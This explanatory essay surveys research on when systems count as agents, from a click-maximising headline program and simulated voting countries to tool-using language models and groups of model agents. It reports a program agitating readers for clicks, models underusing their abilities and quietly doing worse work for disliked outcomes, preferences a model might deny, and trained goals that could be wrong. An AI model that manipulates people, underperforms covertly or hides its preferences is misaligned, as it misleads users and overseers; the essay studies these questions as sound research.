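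The proof settles a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues discussed. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw the program with the critic as its only agent. In that diagram, the path from the critic's decision to its utility doesn't pass through the reader's mood or the click, so by a standard analysis the program has no incentive to influence either. Yet it plainly agitates readers to get clicks, so someone who examines only the parts can miss what the whole program is doing. Kenton and colleagues showed that their method finds two agents. They suggested that a coarser diagram with one agent would also be accurate, but gave no argument for it.

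But the proof depends on the critic being right about both headlines. A critic isn't penalized for being wrong about a headline that the actor never uses. If it predicts 0.20 for the calm headline and 0 for the alarming one, the actor always picks the calm one, and the critic's prediction for that headline is correct. Each part is then a best response to the other, but the pair earns 0.20 clicks per reader when it could earn 0.50. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this outcome by specifying that the critic gives the expected reward for every action. A real program would have to try the alarming headline occasionally to learn how many clicks it gets.

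The critic might even do better with the false prediction. When the chance of a click is *p* and the critic predicts *p*, its average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for the alarming headline and 0.16 for the calm one. A best response takes the actor's policy as given, so this difference doesn't affect it. A critic whose policy allowed for the actor's reaction would steer the actor to the calm headline, and the pair would pursue predictable readers instead of clicks.

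### A shared goal is not enough

Having the same goal doesn't guarantee that two parts form one agent, even though parts with different goals can form one. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example. In a version with people, two friends want to meet for lunch but can't contact each other. Meeting at the restaurant is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the café is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing.

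A single agent with this goal would send both friends to the restaurant. But if both expect to meet at the café, neither can do better by going to the restaurant alone. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple model has only one. So the friends aren't a collective agent in this sense, even though they agree completely about what they want.

They would pass if each chose assuming that the other would adapt. Each would then work out that choosing the restaurant leads to a lunch worth 2, and both would go there. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first-mover rationality. When only the critic in the headline program reasoned this way, its reasoning turned the program away from clicks. So whether a group is one agent can depend on how its members reason about each other as well as on what they want.

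### Five countries vote on pollution

Their second case replaces many members with one agent. Five simulated countries, with 1,000 citizens between them, each vote on how much to pollute. Pollution comes with production, which citizens value up to a point, but everyone suffers from the world total. Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether each country behaves as if it had a utility function of its own,

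*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²,

where *q* is the country's pollution and *Q* is the world total. *A* measures how much the country gains from polluting, *B* how quickly those gains run out, and *D* how much the world's pollution harms it.

To find the country's best response, hold the other countries' pollution fixed and ask what a little more of its own would do. One more unit of *q* also adds one unit to *Q*, so utility is highest where

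*A* − 2*Bq* − 2*DQ* = 0, which gives *q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

Each country's pollution depends on the total, which depends on every country's pollution. Adding up the equations for all the countries and solving for the total gives

*Q* = ½ Σ(*A*/*B*) / (1 + Σ(*D*/*B*)).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing its pollution alone.

If two countries both have *A* = 8, *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.5, total emissions are ½ × 16 / (1 + 1) = 4 units, and each country emits 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. If a campaign then persuades the first country's citizens to care less about goods whose production pollutes, and its *A* falls to 6, the total falls to ½ × 14 / 2 = 3.5. The first country now emits 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 units and the second emits 4 − 1.75 = 2.25.

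The second country pollutes more than before, although the campaign never reached it and nobody there changed their mind. With less pollution coming from abroad, an extra unit of its own does less damage, so it now does better by polluting a little more. This increase offsets a third of the first country's cut. A factory that emitted 2 units whatever happened elsewhere would not have responded. The second country's response is evidence of agency because, when the consequences of its choice changed, it moved to the level that was now best for its goal.

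The evidence is not conclusive, because the second country might have an old law that sets its pollution at 4 minus half the world total, which would produce the same 2.25 units. Making the country immune to pollution, so that its *D* falls to zero, could distinguish the two explanations. An agent would then raise its pollution to 4 units, while the law would leave it at 2.25. The simulation did not include a test like this, because only the amount citizens gained from polluting was changed.

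### Three ways to count the votes

In the simulation, each citizen has a utility function of the same form as the country's, with randomly chosen numbers. The smallest country has 99 citizens and the largest 412. Jørgensen and colleagues repeatedly lowered the citizens' desire for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how every country would vote under three voting rules.

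- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves.** Citizens report their utility functions, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. A system of payments makes honesty the best policy for each citizen.
- **Median.** Each citizen votes for a level, and the country adopts the middle one.
- **Random dictator.** The country draws one citizen at random and adopts that citizen's goal.

Suppose three citizens favour 1, 2 and 6 units of pollution, and differ only in how much they gain from it. With the other countries' pollution held fixed, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule gives 3 units, which is the average, and the median rule gives 2. The random dictator rule gives 1, 2 or 6, each with probability one third. Since the citizens vote on a single number, none of these rules can produce the contradictions that arise when a group decides linked questions by majority vote.

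A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes to predict each country's new ratio of *A* to *B* from the citizens' new wishes. The equations above then predicted pollution for 500 further changes. A baseline predicted that pollution would stay where it was before the wishes changed. The errors below are the average sizes of the mistakes, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Compared with baseline |
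|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The first rule had to succeed, so this row is mainly a check that the method works. The citizens' utility functions add up to a function of the same form as the country's, with *A*, *B* and *D* equal to the sums of the citizens' numbers. The country is therefore exactly the agent that the simple model describes, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

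The result for the median rule is more informative, because nothing guaranteed it. If the same citizen were always in the middle, the country would behave just like her. But citizens differ in how much they mind the world's pollution, so when other countries change, a different citizen can end up in the middle, and the country's goals then shift slightly. The low error suggests that this shift matters little here, at least for changes of the size simulated.

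The random dictator rule fails because the draw affects pollution more than the change in wishes does. Suppose a campaign lowers all three favourite levels by half a unit. The country's pollution may then be 0.5, 1.5 or 5.5 units. Without knowing the result of the draw, even the best single guess based on these three numbers would be wrong by 1⅔ units on average, over three times the effect of the campaign.

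The random draw also makes it hard to see how a country responds to the others. Under the other two rules, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated *D*/*B* by changing wishes only in other countries and measuring how much a country's pollution fell as the world total rose. With random dictators, drawing someone who loves pollution raises both the country's pollution and the total, so the two appear to rise together. The researchers replaced the estimate with an average of the citizens' own ratios to give the model a better chance, but the model still did worse than the baseline.

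Once the draw is known, a country under a random dictator pursues the dictator's goal as consistently as any country in the simulation, but it has no goal that lasts from one draw to the next. Richard Ngo favours a random ballot for settling values within a coalition of subagents. This ballot has the same weakness if the subagents don't find a compromise first.

The voting rules also differ in whether the country's goals are distinct from those of its citizens. Under the median rule, the country pursues what some citizen wants. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, it may aim for a level that is no citizen's favourite, such as the 3 units above, although one can still calculate its goal by adding up the citizens' goals.

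Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it differs greatly from real states. It assumes that every vote ends in an equilibrium, but programs that learn by playing against each other can cycle without settling. It also assumes that countries have utility functions of the same form as their citizens', and that new wishes affect only the ratio of *A* to *B*. Those assumptions hold exactly only under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule.

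The baseline is also easy to beat because it predicts no change, and simply assuming that people who want less pollution will vote for less would do better. A harder baseline would be a network that predicts pollution directly from citizens' wishes, without assuming that countries have goals. If it predicted equally well, the case for calling the countries agents would rest on other advantages, such as predicting how a country would react to a foreign policy that nobody has tried.

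### Parts that never respond

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that the whole can't be a non-trivial agent if every part follows the same rule whatever rules the rest of the world follows. This is because any change in the simple model's other rules corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The parts keep the same rules after that change, so the whole reacts to each situation as it did before, whereas a non-trivial agent would have to react differently at least once.

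The result holds only if the simple model distinguishes between the situations that the whole reacts to. Suppose an office always pays 10 euros to applicants from the north and 20 euros to those from the south. In a model that records only that someone applied, the average payment would rise if a larger share of applicants came from the south. The office would appear to have changed its policy, although every clerk was still following the same rule.

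The result implies that, in Graham Allison's second model of the missile crisis, the Soviet Union could not have been a non-trivial agent if every Soviet organisation had followed its routines regardless of the consequences. For it to be one, at least one part had to respond to the consequences, and Khrushchev did. Responsive parts are not enough, though, since the two friends both respond to their circumstances and still don't form one agent.

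The result seems to imply that people can't be agents, because they are made of atoms, which follow the same laws whatever happens. johnswentworth (2020) calls this the reductive agency problem in *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*.

Whether the result applies depends largely on what the modeller counts as a rule. When someone learns that a restaurant has closed, connections in her brain change. If the modeller treats those connections as ordinary variables, the rules that govern them are the laws of physics, which stay the same, so the result applies and excludes her. If the modeller treats the connections as part of her policy, her policy has changed, and the result doesn't apply.

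MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to sort the variables from the rules by hand, and that it gives only a yes or no. Jørgensen and colleagues' definitions also rely on that sorting. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score that doesn't. It measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

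0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any goal that the mouse's behaviour can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because the goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour as well as the goal of getting cheese predicts the first mouse's. The score depends only on what the mouse does in the situation at hand, so a mouse with a fixed reflex scores as well as one that would adapt if the cheese moved the other way.

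Neither approach takes into account how the parts think. Jørgensen and colleagues say their definition isn't meant to cover everything philosophers mean by agency. Their simulated citizens vote for what suits them and don't need any idea of acting together, whereas Pettit requires the members of a group agent to take part knowingly. The test also doesn't check for the internal states that List requires.

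Leaving the operator out of a model can make the radio-controlled table-top robot wrongly appear to be a non-trivial agent. When the operator is included, the robot simply follows the radio signal. Its rule stays the same if someone rewires the wheels to turn backwards, and the operator adapts. Without the operator in the model, the robot itself seems to learn to drive with reversed wheels.

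## A single language model with tools: one goal, several or none

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to find out why a web page loads slowly and fix it. The assistant opens some files, runs the page, finds that it fetches the same picture forty times, changes a line of code and runs the page again. Unlike the table-top robot under radio control, it takes these steps without anyone steering it. But it started only because the programmer typed a request, which also supplied its goal.

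### Which part is the agent

The assistant has five main parts. The model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The instructions are text from the developer and the user. The memory holds what has happened so far in the task, and perhaps notes from earlier tasks. The tools are programs that search the web, run code or send messages. The loop is ordinary software that picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the model again. When the text includes a tool request, the loop runs the tool and adds the result to the text.

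On List's conditions, the agent is the whole system. The note about the forty fetches represents how things are, the request specifies how they should be, and the tools let the system act on both. The model alone can only give probabilities, and the loop would run any model towards any goal. If the programmer changes the request, the system pursues a different goal with the same skill, whereas changing the model makes it pursue the same goal more or less skilfully and may change which requests it refuses. Any goals that come from training therefore stay with the model when it is used in another system, while the goal in a request usually lasts only as long as the task.

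Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that agents have to different degrees, from representing their surroundings to acting without outside control. They observe that people still set most of the end goals of AI agents, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and that the systems choose only subgoals and plans. That limits the systems' autonomy, but a goal set by someone else can still be a goal. A soldier carrying out an order is an agent, and Chai and Railton are willing to call even a robot vacuum cleaner a limited kind of agent.

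### A goal or a speed limiter

*Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* calls language models marginal because developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid sexual content. If these are subgoals, a language model has several, which makes it a minimal complex agent, just as a thermostat is a minimal simple one. The blog post also allows that these could instead be a mixture of design constraints and selection pressure. They would then resemble the speed limiter on a lorry, which restricts the driver but isn't one of the lorry's goals. In that case, a language model would have only the goal in the request, and while waiting for a request it would presumably be a tool.

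A trained constraint works like a goal if it influences choices that no rule covers and competes with the system's other goals. A driver who cares about safety slows down in fog and weighs the delay against the risk, whereas a speed limiter has no effect until the lorry reaches the limit. The constraint's origin can't settle whether it is a goal, because natural selection gave animals hunger, and getting food is still one of their goals.

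### How hard a model tries

It isn't obvious that models fully pursue even the goal in the request. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. The model measures well enough to reach 17.5 cm, but it builds 17 cm. Its score is its gain over random picking divided by the gain it was capable of, or 2/2.5 = 0.8. A less capable model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

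The blocks in the experiment were virtual and between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure every block many times and take the average. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately a model could measure blocks as a separate task. They then simulated how well it would build if it measured that accurately during the larger task.

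Of eight models tested in March and April 2025, most fell short of a full score. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

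The best models were more persistent when they were given the heights and had to plan and build two equal towers. The program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted them with an excerpt from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still came close to what their abilities allowed, which is some evidence of the flexibility that Pettit requires.

A low score could come from a simple agent that pursues its goal weakly or from a complex agent that trades that goal off against others. The score can't distinguish the two because it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The models tested are also several generations old, and the experiment left out models that reason at length before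 acting because those models often made up the program's replies.

### Preferences without incentives

Goals that come from training are harder to measure, because nobody has to state them in a prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each one. They then gave every outcome an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*², so that

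P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. When the formula fits well, a single scale of value accounts for the model's choices.

The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The scale also implied exchange rates between different things. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. One would expect a complex agent that weighs its goals to have such exchange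 rates, provided that they guide what it does.

Some evidence suggests that a model's apparent values depend on how the question is asked. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' answers to questionnaires shift with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the required answer format. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' values look more or less consistent depending on how researchers ask about them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes how to check for this, for example by presenting the same medical programme first by how many people it saves and then by how many die. This criticism weakens the questionnaires more than the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, because the coherence they found survived rephrasing, translation into seven languages and irrelevant text before the question, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes*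 also reports.

A more serious doubt is whether these preferences have any effect outside such choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time. That is still a stated choice, and the model gives up nothing by making it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave models a reason to work harder. They used seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. These models' choices were also coherent, in that a ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the others.

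Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. It was told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. For each task, it wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the models' preferences made no detectable difference to their work.

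The models could have done better, since simply urging them to do well produced the winning entry 76.8 per cent of the time. They did no better for a preferred outcome than for no outcome at all. A person who would rather save lives in one country than in another might work equally hard for both, but most people would probably try harder to save lives than to win a prize with no further consequences. Perhaps the models treated the sponsor as fictional, but then a harmful sponsor shouldn't have mattered either.

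When winning would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one written with no sponsor, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. A filter would have blocked the request or let it through, but the models complied and did worse work. This suggests that safety training can leave something in a model that competes with the user's request, which would make the assistant a minimal complex agent. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two prompts also differed in whether they mentioned a cause, and a harmless cause would have been a fairer comparison. The preferences between countries or species look much less like goals, since they predict what a model chooses when asked but not how well it does a task.

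### A steady wrong goal or a mess

If training can leave a goal in a model, it can leave the wrong one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that success at a task is weak evidence against a wrong goal, because doing what people ask may also serve a different goal. Failures may be more informative. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as one might expect from steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or differently each time.

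They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "incoherence", so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

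Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest ones.

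In a separate experiment, they trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned which point to move towards before they learned to do so reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI systems are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. That may be right, but variance in a system's errors doesn't show that it has no goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a steady goal but inconsistent results. Bias doesn't establish a goal either, since a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle need not have one. The tasks also had clear right answers, so there was little risk that developers had rewarded the wrong thing. When developers do reward the wrong thing,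 Hägele and colleagues expect bias to make up most of the error as models improve. Their results are also already dated, because the models are from 2025.

### One model with several rankings

A model's choices could also be inconsistent because it switches between several goals, each consistent on its own. Suppose a model has three rankings (A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B) and picks one at random for each question. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, although none of the rankings contains one. A court of three judges can contradict itself in a similar way even when each judge is consistent.

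*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examined the preferences of seven fairly small language models. The models compared jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the car dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels, and found that a single ranking with independent random errors couldn't explain the models' choices. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as one ranking, and did best on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

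This is compatible with the coherence that Zhou and Ackerman found, because one ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still leave errors that follow a pattern. The number of rankings differed between models. For the car dilemmas, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, which favored protecting children and pregnant women. GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of almost four equally common rankings.

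Chawla and colleagues call a model a "parliament of thoughts", but their results on factual questions make it harder to treat each ranking as a member with its own goals. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it gives no reason to think that the rankings have different goals. The rankings in the car dilemmas may reflect different values or similar confusion about the people described. The highest counts of rankings, close to five, are also doubtful, because the method became less reliable at five rankings in tests on artificial data. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models choose as if they had several rankings.

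### Subagents as probability distributions

A clear definition of subagents would make them easier to look for in a model. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer one in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Richard Ngo, the third author, also proposed coalitional agency. The paper represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which for a language model are the possible next tokens. The idea comes partly from active inference, in which a prediction can function as a goal, so giving an outcome a high probability counts as favouring it.

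The whole is a weighted geometric average of its parts:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ / *Z*,

where the weights *β* add up to 1 and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This suits neural networks because a language model computes a score for each token and then exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Adding scores from different parts therefore multiplies their probabilities.

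Part *i* values an outcome at ln *P*ᵢ(*o*). It belongs to the group if it does at least as well on average when the whole decides as when it decides alone:

Σ *P*(*o*) ln *P*ᵢ(*o*) ≥ Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) ln *P*ᵢ(*o*).

Suppose a model has two equally weighted parts and can reply with a joke, a plain answer or a warning. Both parts usually produce a plain answer, but the first sometimes produces a joke and the second a warning.

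| Who decides | Joke | Plain answer | Warning | Average value to part 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 | −0.540 |
| Part 2 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | −1.070 |
| Geometric average | 0.049 | 0.902 | 0.049 | −0.509 |
| Ordinary average | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.805 |

The example is symmetrical, so parts 1 and 2 each gain 0.031 from the geometric average. Each part almost rules out the other's second choice, so multiplying their probabilities makes jokes and warnings rarer and the plain answer they both favour more likely. Parts that share a favourite can still lose by joining. If each gave the plain answer a probability of only 0.60 and its own second choice 0.39, each would lose about 0.18.

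In general, a part's gain is

*H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ),

where the entropy *H* measures how spread out a distribution is, and the last term measures how far the whole departs from the part. For part 1 this is 0.540 − 0.389 − 0.120 = 0.031. Every part gains only if the whole is more concentrated than each part, by enough to make up for the departure.

The parts can't all benefit when there are only two outcomes. If one part gives a joke a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6, the whole's probability falls between them, so the first part gets less of what it favours. With three or more outcomes, a group of any size can benefit all its members, though for some sets of parts no choice of weights achieves this. Under an ordinary average, no part can gain unless another loses.

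An ordinary average amounts to letting one randomly chosen part decide. The mixture of rankings in Chawla and colleagues works the same way. If we treated those rankings as agents in this sense, they wouldn't form a group that benefits all its members.

The definition meets Kulveit's main requirement because combining distributions produces another distribution, which can be combined again. Replacing a part with suitable smaller parts leaves the whole unchanged. But what benefits a part may not benefit the smaller parts inside it. For example, a job may suit a worker overall but leave her desire for sleep less satisfied.

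The definition also has odd consequences. It uses the same numbers for beliefs and desires, so a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 counts as favouring rain. It also partly rewards decisiveness. If part 1 always gave the plain answer, its average value would be −0.223 even without part 2, which is better than any value in the table.

The mathematics also doesn't show that a real network contains such parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different parts. With two parts of equal weight, one can choose almost any distribution as *P*₁ and make *P*₂ proportional to *P*²/*P*₁. So a split exists whatever is going on inside the model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the parts needn't correspond to a recognisable personality or a particular circuit.

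The same caution applies to what Lee and colleagues prove about the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Some users and researchers have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out the opposite behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' theory, if training gives a friendly part more weight but the whole has to stay close to what it was, some opposing part must also gain weight unless other friendly parts lose it. They also prove that, for small changes, bringing out the hostile part and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the friendly part alone.

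The first result follows almost directly from the requirement that the whole barely change, since something has to offset the friendly part's extra weight. It explains a real model's behaviour only if the model has such parts and training keeps it that close to its starting point. Finding the same part in the network's internal activity during several different tasks would be better evidence. Chawla and colleagues suggest a similar check for their rankings.

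## A group of language-model agents: a collection or a whole

A language model that runs in a loop with tools can meet List's conditions for agency, so a group of such systems can have agents as its parts. That doesn't make the group an agent, or even more than a collection. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether the members of such a group coordinate in ways that studying each one alone would miss.

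### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's game, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents are told only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see each other's numbers, and they aren't told how many agents are playing.

Suppose the target is 123. If all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, which is too low, and if all ten guess 13, it is 130, which is too high. Agents that reason alike will go back and forth between the two guesses. To succeed, they need something like seven 12s and three 13s, so agents with the same information have to behave differently.

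Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the middle of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction for each agent to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might play, and to adjust its guess to complement theirs.

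### Information that no member carries alone

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things carry jointly but none carries alone. For example, a staircase light might have a switch at each end and be on whenever the two switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, you learn nothing about whether the light is on by looking at only one. Looking at both gives you one bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and all of it is synergy. If the switches always moved together and either one controlled the light, each would carry the whole bit, and the information would be redundant.

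In a group, the information of interest is about the future. One of Riedl's measures compares how well the state of the whole group predicts its next state with how well the members predict it separately:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V* is the group's error (its total minus the target), *X*ₖ is the guess of agent *k*, and *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. A positive *S* means that the group's current error gives more information about its future error than the members' guesses do when each is measured separately and the results are added. The measure can miss synergy when members duplicate each other, because it subtracts the same information once for each of them.

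A second measure is how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about both their next guesses, beyond what either current guess reveals alone. A third is how much three agents' guesses reveal about the group's next error, which shows whether the agents' behaviour is related to the task.

| Result | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole predicts more than its members (*S* above zero) | Yes (*p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | Yes (*p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | Yes (*p* = 0.02) |
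| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No (*p* = 0.97) | No (*p* = 0.85) | Yes (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

Groups without personas had synergy, but their members' guesses did little to predict the group's next error. When the agents were given personas, more groups had members who differed consistently, for example by always guessing lower than the rest. Also telling the agents to think about each other increased these differences, and the members' guesses predicted the group's next error only with this instruction.

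Riedl says the third condition turns a collection of individuals into a collective. The result is less striking because the prompt had told the agents to complement each other. Data from three agents also predicted the group's error no better than data from the best two, which suggests that the groups held together more through agreement than through a complicated division of labour. The proportion of groups that found the target didn't differ significantly between the three prompts.

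Coordination seemed to matter within the groups. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (*p* = 0.014). A plausible reason is that members need to respond to the same error, which makes them partly redundant, but correct it in different ways.

### Ruling out chance and timing

Measures like these tend to show information where there is none, because short games contain accidental patterns. Riedl therefore recalculated them on scrambled versions of each game. Some versions swapped the guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the total but erased who had guessed what. Others rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which broke the connection between earlier and later behaviour. Riedl counted synergy only if it exceeded the level in the scrambled games.

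Agents can also seem to coordinate because they all narrow their guesses at a similar pace, so Riedl removed each agent's trend over time. In a further check, he subtracted the behaviour of imaginary agents that mechanically halve the remaining range and ignore the other agents. Such agents succeed only when the target happens to divide evenly among them.

These checks leave the evidence uneven. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the test for a positive *S* at the usual 5 per cent level, fewer than chance would produce. The overall result comes from pooling all the groups, so presumably many had slight synergy and few had much. The pairwise results also depend on how Riedl processed the data. He usually sorted guesses into two levels, high and low. With three levels, when he removed trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the third condition failed (*p* = 0.99).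 When he subtracted the mechanical agents instead, only the third condition passed (*p* = 0.025). He reasonably regards that comparison as stricter, but a result that reverses with the baseline needs repeating on other tasks.

Riedl also ran the game with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. The smaller Llama rarely found the target, while the other three succeeded in 51 to 75 per cent of games and showed signs of synergy on at least some tests. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got stuck trying to work out how 8 could be too low and 9 too high, so Riedl had to instruct it to repeat its last guess if it kept revising its answer.

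*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people with four models on the same kind of game. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, is slightly newer than GPT-4.1. Neither study includes a model released in 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

Maini and colleagues found that when the feedback gave the size of the error, 19 per cent of people in large groups kept the same number for a whole game, which helped their group by leaving fewer people to coordinate. No language-model agent did this. The models also overreacted. If a group's total was 20 too high, people typically lowered it by about 15 and the models by about 28. But in small groups that were told only "too high" or "too low", several models needed fewer rounds than people did.

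### What a measure of synergy can establish

Riedl later defended the general approach with Fernando Rosas, who helped develop the underlying theory. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), they argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about outcomes that matter for the task. This gives people who disagree about whether a team is "more than the sum of its parts" something to measure. By this criterion, identical agents behaving identically can't form such a team, because each one's behaviour carries the same information.

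But the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to measure redundancy. The last choice matters even for two switches. Suppose a light is on only when both are up, and each is independently up half the time. Knowing one switch's position gives 0.311 bits of information about the light, and knowing both gives 0.811. A common rule treats the 0.311 bits that either switch could supply as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another method, which Riedl and Rosas work through, counts as synergy only what can be revealed about the light without revealing the position of either switch. That is at most whether the switches match, which gives 0.311 bits. The wiring is the same in both calculations, so a group's synergy can't be stated without specifying the method.

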